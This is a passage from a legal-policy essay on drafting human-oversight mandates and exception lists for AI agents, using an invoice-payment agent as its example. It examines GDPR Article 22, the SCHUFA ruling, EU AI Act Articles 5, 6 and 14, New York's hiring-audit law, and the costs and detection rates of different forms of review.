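It also matters how the risky deployer spends its 25. If it repairs its system until the system passes, a default of 30 has done some good even though both companies apply. Karkkainen calls rules with this effect action-forcing. If it pays consultants to make a bad system look good, the regulator has exempted a dangerous system. The law should require evidence that is hard to produce without a safe system, such as the agent's error rate on several thousand payments that people had already checked. A written assessment is weaker evidence because either company could commission one.

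Even declarations can sort companies if lying is expensive. Say a false declaration carries a fine of 200 and the regulator catches one in ten. Lying then costs the risky deployer 1 for the form and an expected 20 in fines, which is more than the default of 10, so only the safe deployer declares. This needs audits, and a company that can pay the fine. (The EU's AI Act asks for a little more than a declaration: a provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk rules has to document why.)

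How strictly the default is enforced also matters. If a company that ignores the requirement to have people approve payments has a one-in-five chance of a fine of 15, its expected cost is 3, and neither deployer applies.

Something similar happened under the US Endangered Species Act, which forbids landowners to harm listed animals, including by seriously damaging their habitat. Since 1982 landowners have been able to get a permit by submitting a plan to limit the harm, but for years hardly anyone did. Karkkainen explains that plans were expensive and approval uncertain, while someone who quietly cleared the land would probably escape notice. Then the federal government moved to list the California gnatcatcher, a songbird whose habitat stretched across some fast-growing counties in southern California. Landowners and developers drew up regional plans with officials and conservationists, and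 by September 2001 more than 360 habitat plans covered 30 million acres. Some landowners thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that it comes close.

Real companies also differ in what the default costs them. A rule that hardly affects a company sending 100 payments a month would require a whole department at one sending 100,000. The small company may never apply for an exception, even if its agent is safe, while the large one may apply even if its agent is risky. To learn about risk from who applies, a regulator has to compare companies of similar size.

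### Proposals that start from a ban

Some proposals for AI use a much harsher default than human approval. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) observe that policymakers tend to presume that a firm's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. Malgieri and Pasquale would reverse the presumption for some developers. Under their system of "unlawfulness by default", a developer would have to show before deployment that its AI met clear requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. This amounts to licensing, and the published version is titled *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023).

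A ban costs a developer everything it hoped to earn from the product, so nearly all developers will apply, as both deployers do when the default costs 30. The licensing office then learns little from who applies and has to sort the applicants itself. Some of the five requirements are easier to judge than others. A developer with an inaccurate system will struggle to fake good results on a test that the office runs. "Appropriateness" is harder to judge because a good lawyer can write a persuasive case for almost any use, and charges about the same whether the system is safe or not.

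O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a similar ban for the executive branch of the US government. Soldiers and civil servants can resist an abusive order, but he worries that a government could build AI systems that always obey. Congress would list the functions most open to abuse, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and prohibit AI in them by default. To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a proposal with a technical description, test results, safeguards and limits on who could use the system and for what. Congress would negotiate changes and then approve that deployment by ordinary statute. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

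The executive would be in the miller's position, because it knows the system and has to describe it to get what it wants. O'Keefe argues that Congress can't foresee all the design choices that make an AI system safe, but can much more easily assess claims about a particular system.

O'Keefe would have Congress approve two classes in advance. The first is systems that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, for which he suggests "narrow" AI, built for a limited task. The second is testing and development, because without it an agency would have no results to put in a proposal. Congress would also fund this work generously, which lowers the cost of proof for good and bad systems alike. O'Keefe thinks it is manageable to define "testing" so that agencies can't use it to get around the ban. That may be optimistic, because an agency that can't get approval has a strong incentive to run a pilot for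 years.

O'Keefe takes the gridlock objection most seriously. A divided Congress might leave good systems unapproved for reasons unrelated to safety, and the government would do its work less well. Gridlock would also discourage disclosure wherever deployers can tolerate the default. The deployer that can spend 4 to prove safety and save 10 if approved won't bother if its chance of approval is only three in ten, because the expected saving is 3.

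O'Keefe replies that automating the executive branch without more aggressive congressional oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. He would also give Congress its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. The experts would help members understand a proposal but could not make them vote on it, and O'Keefe admits the new resources probably wouldn't wake Congress from its "current slumber".

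A bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress started from the opposite presumption. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the bill's confidential text in October 2026.

The choice between these presumptions matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because whoever has the burden of proof then loses. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal the developer could not deploy the model, while under the Anthropic bill the government could not stop it. A developer that has to prove safety also has a reason to run tests. One that is allowed to deploy until the government proves its case might benefit from not collecting evidence that could end up in court, like the polluters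 under ordinary regulation. The government would then need another source of information, such as compulsory testing or reporting.

One argument for the bill's approach is that a slow or hostile agency would not keep a useful model off the market. The approach limits a regulator's power well, but it is a poor way to get developers to disclose what they know.

### What the regulator may still not learn

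Many companies won't know how risky their systems are, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. Suppose a deployer faces a default that costs 10. To escape it, the deployer must spend 5 on testing and, if the results are good, another 4 on proof. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its system is safe, testing is just worthwhile, because a 90% chance of saving 6 is worth 5.4. At 80%, that falls to 4.8, so the deployer accepts the default and never finds out whether the system is safe. This is tolerable because people still check the system's payments, but the regulator learns least about the systems whose owners are least confident they are safe.

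Sometimes no single company could identify the risk on its own, because the developer and the bank each know only part of what matters, as Reed and colleagues noted. Craswell raises the same difficulty for contracts, where it may be unclear which party is better informed and so which one the default should disadvantage. A law that puts the burden of proof on the bank should at least require the developer to hand over its test results.

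Safe companies may also stay quiet to protect trade secrets. If disclosure would cost a safe deployer 7 in lost competitive advantage and 4 for the proof, it is better off accepting a default that costs 10, and the regulator may mistake the company for a risky one. Schwartz and Scott describe a similar reluctance among buyers who face a seller with market power, because the seller could use what they reveal to charge them more. Confidential review would reduce the company's loss, but outsiders couldn't check the evidence. One compromise is to keep the system's details confidential and publish the test results.

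Some companies will accept the default permanently. That would usually count as a failure in contract theory, but under an oversight mandate it is acceptable as long as the oversight works, since the risky agents are the ones people should be checking. It becomes a problem if the only penalty is a fine that a rich company can treat as a business expense. A default can also be too cheap to satisfy. Proposition 65 warnings are everywhere in California, perhaps because putting up a sign often costs less than proving that an exposure is harmless.

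Other developers will change their plans so that the default no longer applies. US federal agencies have to write a long environmental impact statement before any action that would "significantly" affect the environment. Many instead add measures that bring the expected harm below that threshold, so they can write a much shorter assessment. Agencies make about 50,000 findings of no significant impact a year, and Karkkainen thinks a large share probably rely on such measures. He argues that this can still improve the government's environmental performance. But the agency chooses the measures without the full study, so Congress gets less of the information it wanted.

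A regulator also has to understand what it receives. If its staff can't tell sound test results from padded ones, the risky deployer can buy a plausible file for 6 instead of spending 25, and both deployers will apply to escape a default that costs 10. A legislature can pay for expert staff, as O'Keefe proposes, or it can reduce how much they have to read. California's regulators could study a chemical once and publish a number for businesses to compare with their own emissions. Similarly, if the first hundred applications showed that agents rarely made mistakes on small payments to familiar accounts, a payment regulator could recommend a listed exception for those payments and stop asking each company for a file.

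## Defining which AI actions are covered and what oversight they need

Reclassification, or arguing that the law never covered the agent, is easier for a company than claiming an exception, and the regulator usually learns nothing from it. A loosely worded trigger can therefore work as an unlisted exception with no conditions. The drafter also has to say what a covered company must do, because "human oversight" could mean anything from approving each payment to reading a monthly report.

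### The word "solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions much like a strict default with listed exceptions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that the article applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based "solely" on automated processing, and it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

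Such a decision is unlawful unless:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the company;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on one of these exceptions must still disclose that the decision is automated and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must also at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

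Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications, and a clerk confirms all of them in four hours, or about 14 seconds each. If the clerk's involvement means the decisions are no longer "solely" automated, the lender owes the applicants none of the Article 22 safeguards, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. The lender would then have fewer obligations than under any of the three exceptions.

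Regulators and advisers know about this problem. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review both determines whether a decision is solely automated and is a duty in its own right. The report warns against token reviews and calls for ones that are prompt, competent and "meaningful". That advice is sensible, but "meaningful" is a flexible standard, and here it helps determine whether the mandate applies. The regulator would normally have to prove that the clerk's review was a sham, but the evidence is in the lender's files.

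### The SCHUFA ruling

Lawyers usually call the 2023 case *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and it sells them to banks and other businesses. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

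That argument could have taken both companies outside the rule. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had made no decision. The lender had made one, but could not have explained the score because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU rejected the argument that calculating a credit score only prepares for a decision. The German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that if a lender relies that heavily on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. It reasoned that accepting the argument would create a risk of circumvention and leave a gap in people's protection.

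The court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can break without anyone having objected. The article is also phrased as a person's "right" not to be subject to certain decisions, which might suggest that the person has to object first. The ruling came more than five years after OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. A drafter who means to impose a duty on companies should word it as a duty.

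The ruling's test is how much influence the automated output has, so it is harder to evade by placing a person at the end of the process. But applying the test requires a finding of fact about how lenders behave. A court might well decide differently if loan officers departed from the score in a fifth of cases, and someone would have to collect data on how often they do.

The same difficulty could arise with invoices. Suppose a company uses a vendor's software to give every invoice a fraud score, and a clerk pays every invoice that scores below 10. A law that applies to payments "made by an AI agent" would not cover these payments, because the clerk sends the money.

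### The British reversal and the EU's proposed amendment

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a replacement for Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

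The old structure still applies to sensitive data. The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, bars a company from making a significant decision with such data by solely automated means unless it meets a listed condition. One condition is that the person has explicitly agreed to the processing of all the data the decision uses.

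Under the new text, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. This is clearer than the EU wording, but it doesn't define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, a minister may declare that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A careful minister could use this power to rule out 14-second reviews, but a less careful one could accept them and so exempt a whole class of decisions without changing the list of exceptions.

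One argument for the British approach is that it weakens the incentive to stage a review. Under a prohibition, a company without a valid exception needs a human in the process to operate, while under the new rules including one only lets it avoid some safeguards. The drawback is that human intervention now comes mostly after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. That can still help a rejected borrower, but it is little use to a company whose agent has already paid a fraudster.

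The EU may loosen its own rule through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, says the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so nobody could object that automation was not strictly "necessary". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the proposal would abandon the model of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

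The Commission's changes to Article 22 may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop them. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on the package in October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Article 22 stays as it is until Parliament and the member states agree.

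### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits rather than human oversight, but its trigger has a similar weakness. Employers that use an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output must be the only factor, must outweigh every other factor or must be able to override a human conclusion. (The US government's rules for its own AI contain a comparable test, which asks whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision.)

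Only the employer knows how much weight it gives the tool. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview can conclude that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anybody. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites for the required documents and found audits from only a small minority. They could not tell whether the others were breaking the law, had decided that it did not cover them or used no such tools, because the audit is missing from the website in all three cases.

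The city also had trouble telling them apart. In an audit of the city's enforcement published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city for relying on complaints, of which it had received very few. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about. When the auditors reviewed companies the city had already checked, they found many more possible violations than the city had.

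A modest remedy would be to require employers to disclose publicly any scoring tool they use and, if they think the law does not cover it, to explain why in one paragraph. Some would give bad reasons, but an inspector can check them, and false ones could carry a penalty.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

For companies that do fall under a mandate, the next issue is what a person must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to say. It requires providers, the companies that develop or market a system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

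- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so Article 14 is mostly a flexible standard. It has one strict rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has a listed exception for police, border, migration and asylum work where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

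Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification is hard to apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The paper gives the example of an agent that trains a company's staff on the job. The agent might or might not count as part of a vocational training institution, and its provider normally makes that judgment itself.

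The invoice agent would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent to the EU rules that apply to them. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk and may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. One that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. This is reasonable for the Act, whose high-risk list reflects concern for people's safety and fundamental rights, but a payments law that used the same test would miss most payments.

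The duties for high-risk systems will also start later, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, because the postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025 became law in mid-2026.

The Act also divides responsibility for oversight oddly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent people, follow the instructions and suspend the system if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly require deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. For example, an employer might switch off a screen that the vendor built for recruiters to review each rejected candidate. The general duty to follow instructions may be enough to prevent this, but a drafter could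 avoid the doubt by placing the duty to review on whoever runs the agent.

### Whether anyone can follow an agent in real time

A more basic objection from Gardhouse and colleagues is that Article 14 assumes a person can understand what an agent is doing as it happens and stop it in time. Agents may work much faster than people and may start other agents to do part of the job. An automatic stop button works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent money or published a document. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) calls the broader conflict between required human control and autonomous systems a "human oversight paradox".

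Arithmetic supports the objection. If the invoice agent pays a month's 10,000 invoices in one 20-minute batch, it sends 500 payments a minute. If a person takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and press "stop", the agent sends another 250 payments in that time.

The objection is weaker against requiring approval in advance, because an agent that must wait for permission is only as fast as the person giving it. Companies choose how fast their agents act, and the law can restrict that choice. But waiting removes much of the benefit of using an agent, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge. A legislature therefore has to decide which actions are worth slowing down.

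Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a confidential working draft. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

### Four forms of oversight

The main options differ in when a person reviews the AI's actions and how many they review. The hours below assume three minutes per review and 10,000 invoices a month, 1,500 of which the company pays by a method it cannot reverse.

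| Form of oversight | Reviewer hours a month | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | 500 | Any mistake that the reviewer notices | Reviewers get tired and approve everything |
| Approval before irreversible actions | 75 | Mistakes that the company could not undo | Someone has to decide what is irreversible |
| Live monitoring | As long as the agent runs | The rest of a run that has visibly gone wrong | The agent may be too fast to follow |
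| Later audit of 500 payments | 25 | Repetition of mistakes that have already happened | The money has gone |

Requiring approval for irreversible actions seems like the best trade-off, since it concentrates effort where mistakes are permanent. But the term "irreversible" can also be too vague. A company may call a bank transfer reversible because it can ask for the money back, even if a fraudster has already emptied the account. Actions that are reversible separately may also be irreversible together. For example, an agent can restore deleted files from a backup, unless it deletes the backup too. It is safer for the law to name the types of action that need approval than to let the company or the agent classify each action.

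A law can also make some actions reversible. If the bank holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, the company has a day to cancel it. The delay does little harm when an invoice isn't urgent, but the hold helps only if somebody checks the payment in that time.

A later audit is poor at catching isolated mistakes. If 20 of the 10,000 payments are harmful, a random sample of 500 will on average contain one of them. An audit is much better at detecting repeated mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small office shop. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A spreadsheet of a month's discounts would reveal the problem, even though each discount looks harmless on its own. An improved version later ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave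 away a PlayStation 5. A person who had to approve any item worth over $100 could easily have stopped that.

These forms of oversight therefore work best in combination. For invoices, a sensible mix might be approval for payments to new accounts, an automatic hourly limit on the agent's payments, and a monthly audit of the rest. The limit reduces the harm done when people react slowly. If the agent can send only 50 payments an hour, a person who takes half an hour to notice a problem lets through about 25.

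### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Governments required human oversight of algorithms long before AI agents existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He also found that requiring oversight can make matters worse by making a faulty system look respectable. An agency can point to the official who signed each decision, and the official can say they followed the computer's recommendation. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

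Green's evidence is somewhat old, and much of it concerns officials reading a computer's prediction about a person, such as a judge with a defendant's risk score, where it is hard to tell whether any one prediction was wrong. A clerk who compares an account number with last month's has an easier job, so Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic for payments. His proposal still makes sense, because he asks for the detection rate instead of assuming one.

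In early 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software, when nobody obliges them to approve its actions. Experienced users let the agent act without asking in a larger share of sessions than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. This looks more like a move from approval to monitoring than like carelessness. Monitoring may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent whose work can mostly be undone. The finding suggests that a law requiring approval of every action would work against users' habits, and that many would approve the requests without reading them.

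Harmful payments are harder for a reviewer to catch when they are rare. With 20 harmful payments in 10,000, a clerk who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and may go days without seeing a bad invoice. Listed exceptions can help because the cases they remove from review are mostly harmless. The small-payment exception considered earlier raises the harmful share of the remaining payments from one in 500 to about one in 190 with a $1,000 ceiling, or one in 90 with a $5,000 ceiling.

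What this is worth depends on how much more attentive reviewers become. The detection rates below are guesses:

| Exception | Payments to review | Harmful ones among them | Share caught if attention improves | Caught | Caught if the share stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20 | 40% | 8 | 8 |
| Under $1,000, familiar account | 3,000 | 16 | 70% | 11 | 6 |
| Under $5,000, familiar account | 1,000 | 11 | 80% | 9 | 4 |

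If reviewers' attention improves this much, the first exception saves 70% of the work, and reviewers stop more harmful payments than they would by reviewing everything. If their attention doesn't improve, each exception lets more harm through. A legislature can't settle which is true by debate, but a company can easily find out by slipping some fake bad invoices into the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject.

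### Rules for drafting the trigger and the duty

**A mandate should define coverage by events that leave a record.** Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act deliberately does not define "agent", and they advise providers to start by listing an agent's external actions, the data and systems it uses and the people it affects. A drafter can do the same. "Software starts or recommends a payment from the company's account" is a usable trigger because bank and software logs record it. "Autonomous", "significant" and "solely" are poor triggers because they require a judgment that the company usually makes first. One way to test a draft is to ask whether an inspector with only the logs could tell which payments it covers.

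**The law should require human involvement, rather than use its absence to decide which actions are covered.** Under Article 22, a company with a human reviewer can argue that the rule does not apply. If the invoice law instead covers every payment that software starts or recommends, human review becomes the way to comply, and the law can require the company to show that the review was adequate. Including recommended payments also covers the case where a clerk always follows the vendor's fraud score. The law would also apply to companies that already review payments properly, but their extra cost should be small because they would only have to record what they already do.

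The mandate should specify what the reviewer must see. For an invoice, the minimum might be the original document, the matching order, the bank account number and a warning if the company has not used that account before. The agent's summary isn't enough, because if a forged invoice has fooled the agent, the summary will probably contain the same error and may be more persuasive than the forgery. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse a payment, and enough time to do so without being blamed for the delay.

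**The mandate should limit the number of reviews per person.** Otherwise, a company can formally comply by giving all 10,000 invoices to one clerk. At three minutes each, someone who reviews invoices for six hours a day can handle 120. Reviewing 10,000 in a month of 21 working days would take about four full-time people, while 3,000 would take one person and some part-time help. The limit should apply to each named reviewer and count everything they approve, including work for other departments. Three minutes is an assumption, so the regulator should be able to adjust that estimate as evidence comes in.

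Reviewers can satisfy a minimum review time by leaving an invoice open without reading it, so the law could also require a company to insert 50 fake bad invoices each quarter, without telling reviewers which they are, and report how many get through. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers reject 35, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to the low 80s percent, but that is precise enough to identify a company whose reviewers approve everything. The company would need to block payment of the fake invoices, and someone other than the reviewers' manager should choose them, since a manager who wants a good score will choose obvious ones.

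## Writing the list of exceptions

If an invoice law covers every payment that software starts or recommends, it will cover thousands of harmless ones, so it needs exceptions. Each exception will also let through some payments that a person should have checked. The number depends largely on the wording, and drafters of other AI rules have already tried several kinds of wording.

### Exceptions and the wording of the rule

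Schauer originally thought that exceptions differed from the rest of a rule only in phrasing, though d'Almeida later persuaded him otherwise. His 1991 article "Exceptions" concluded from this view that anyone who adds an exception changes the rule, a point Finkelstein (2000) discusses in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*. This matters in a legislature, where someone who would never vote to weaken the approval requirement may readily agree to add another exception.

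Schauer thinks judges should add an exception only when the rule would otherwise produce an absurd result. If they added one whenever the rule failed to serve its purpose, they might as well decide every case from the purpose and ignore the rule.

Finkelstein objects that this view abolishes exceptions, because an exception already in the rule is just part of it and a new one makes a different rule. She argues that some conditions belong outside the rule. For example, a legislature can define murder as killing other than in self-defence, or it can put self-defence in a general provision that applies to many offences. The drafter of an invoice law can likewise put an emergency exception in the sentence about approval, where it excuses only the missing approval, or in a general clause at the end of the statute. The general clause might also excuse the company from keeping records, and then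 nobody could check whether there had been an emergency.

Calling something an exception has legal effects, even if the choice is partly one of wording. It can shift the burden of proof, as in *Cunningham*, and it can lead courts and regulators to read the words narrowly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission reads one set of exceptions in the AI Act narrowly because they depart from protective rules. American courts also used to read exemptions from overtime pay narrowly, until the Supreme Court held in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018) that courts should give these exemptions only a "fair reading". A drafter who wants a narrow reading should therefore say so in the text.

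A list of exceptions also affects the cases left off it. *The Exception Proves the Rule* (Holton, 2010) traces that saying to Cicero's defence of Lucius Cornelius Balbus, whose Roman citizenship had been challenged. Some of Rome's treaties barred it from granting citizenship to the other side's people. The treaty with Balbus's home city had no such clause, so Cicero argued that Rome was free to make him a citizen.

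The same inference helps an oversight law because it implies that unlisted payments need approval. But an unnecessary exception can backfire. If a nervous legislator exempts "payments that a clerk prepares without software", a court may conclude that the law would otherwise cover them. Holton cites an English judge, Lord Kenyon, who refused to draw such a conclusion in 1792 because he thought anxious members of Parliament had added the clause late. Drafters would be unwise to rely on other judges to do the same.

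### Whether a list can be complete

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart doubted that anyone could list all the exceptions to a rule. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines somebody who has promised to visit a friend but would have to neglect a dangerously ill person to do so. Breaking the promise is justified, yet there is still a rule that people should keep promises. Hart concluded that a rule ending in "unless ..." is still a rule, even if nobody can list every exception.

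Holton points out that Hart doesn't explain what "unless" means here. It can't stand for a complete list, because Hart thinks there isn't one, and "unless there is a reason not to" says almost nothing. Holton's solution is to add a condition, which he calls "That's it", to every rule. A rule of the form "if F, then V" becomes "if F and That's it, then V". The condition holds when no other true facts and legal rule supersede the argument. One argument supersedes another if:

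- its facts include all of the other argument's facts and add something to them; and
- its verdict is incompatible with the other's.

In the case of the hospital that needs insulin at two in the morning, the regulator argues that the hospital broke the law because its software paid a new account and nobody approved the payment. The hospital can supersede this argument by adding that there was an emergency and that the law excuses emergencies. The regulator could supersede that in turn by showing that an authorised manager was awake and had ignored the phone. People can keep imagining further facts that would change the outcome, but only true ones count. If there was no emergency and no other excuse, the regulator's first argument stands, so a rule can bind a company even though nobody could list every possible exception.

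Holton writes mainly about law that judges develop case by case. An observer could list all the rules in force at any given moment, but not all the rules a judge might legitimately make in the next case. He thinks judges restrain themselves largely because of their own attitudes about which distinctions are legitimate. In 1898, for instance, the House of Lords decided that it was bound by its earlier rulings, and it kept to this until 1966. Holton compares the decision to a personal resolution, which makes people slower to reconsider but doesn't prevent them from doing so.

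If Hart is right, a closed list of exceptions for payment agents will eventually lead to a bad result, but the law still need not leave every case to discretion. A clause stating that the list is exhaustive could work like the Lords' resolution, by making courts slower to add to it. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, goes further than Holton and denies that legal rules must have open-ended exceptions. Either way, the legislature can decide who should deal with unforeseen cases, and it would be better to decide this openly than to leave it to whichever judge hears the first one.

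### What each entry costs

Bradford (2004) argues that an exemption is efficient only if C > B + T, where C is the cost of regulating the exempt cases, B is the benefit of regulating them and T is the cost of having the exemption. People often leave out T, which arises because someone has to specify the exemption, companies change their behaviour to qualify, and inspectors have to tell exempt cases from the rest. Outsiders may also need to find out who is exempt.

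The two exceptions for small invoices show the difference. Suppose each approval costs $2, reviewers catch 40% of harmful payments, and the exemption costs $0.60 per exempt payment in record-keeping, inspections and invoice-splitting. Suppose also that the average harmful payment loses $500 in the lower band and $1,500 in the upper one.

| Monthly figures, payments to familiar accounts | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $5,000 |
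|---|---|---|
| Exempt payments | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of approvals avoided (C) | $14,000 | $4,000 |
| Losses that approval would have prevented (B) | $800 | $3,000 |
| Cost of the exemption (T) | $4,200 | $1,200 |
| **Net saving** | **$9,000** | **−$200** |

Both exceptions pass the usual test, but the second narrowly fails Bradford's, and a small change in the assumptions would reverse that result. Each new exception also adds some fixed costs, such as guidance and training for inspectors, however few payments it covers, which counts against a long list of small exceptions.

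### Police use of live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three listed exceptions. Such systems compare the faces of passers-by with a database while the camera is running. The European Commission's original proposal already had three exceptions. Parliament wanted an unconditional ban, but the exceptions came back in the final negotiations, as Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, recounts. The wording changed on the way:

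| Provision | Proposal, 2021 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for victims | Potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people of any age |
| Prevention of threats | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or of a terrorist attack | The same for life and safety, but a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" |
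| Search for suspects | 32 categories of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 categories, with a maximum of at least four years |
| Urgent use without prior authorisation | Police can apply during or after use | Police must apply within 24 hours, and must stop and delete everything if refused |

The final list has a tighter entry for suspects and a tighter urgency route than the proposal, but its terrorism entry is looser because it no longer includes the word "imminent". A "foreseeable" attack could be months away, and police in a large city could probably argue in most years that one is foreseeable.

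Police normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority before they use the system. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output. These conditions apply to all three exceptions, which avoids repeating them in each entry and makes it harder for a later amendment to drop a condition unnoticed.

Smuha worries mainly about the equipment that the exceptions allow. A country can install suitable cameras throughout its public places and switch on recognition when a condition is met. The law limits each use, but the cameras that could be used to break it are permanently in place. A company that builds an emergency route around payment approval has the same problem, because the route also exists when there is no emergency. It would be sensible to require that any use of the route automatically alerts someone outside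 the payments team.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that a provider may still sell a system that could foreseeably produce such images if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase puts a flexible standard inside a strict prohibition. This is probably unavoidable because the safeguards change quickly, but it makes a provider's liability depend on what counts as good practice at the time.

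### Four ways out of the high-risk category

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses comes with a second list, in Article 6(3), of grounds on which a listed system escapes the high-risk duties. The 2021 proposal had no such grounds. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed that providers could judge for themselves whether a listed system was truly high-risk, and Smuha notes that Parliament kept the idea. A system is exempt if its task is:

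- a narrow procedural one, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- to improve the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a finished letter;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, such as flagging a teacher whose grading has suddenly changed; or
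- preparatory to an assessment, such as translating the documents.

The examples come from the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. American lawyers tend to give such material little weight, but Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that recitals are vitally important because the EU's highest court reads the text in light of its declared purpose. So in Europe, a drafter can considerably clarify a vague entry by adding examples in the recitals.

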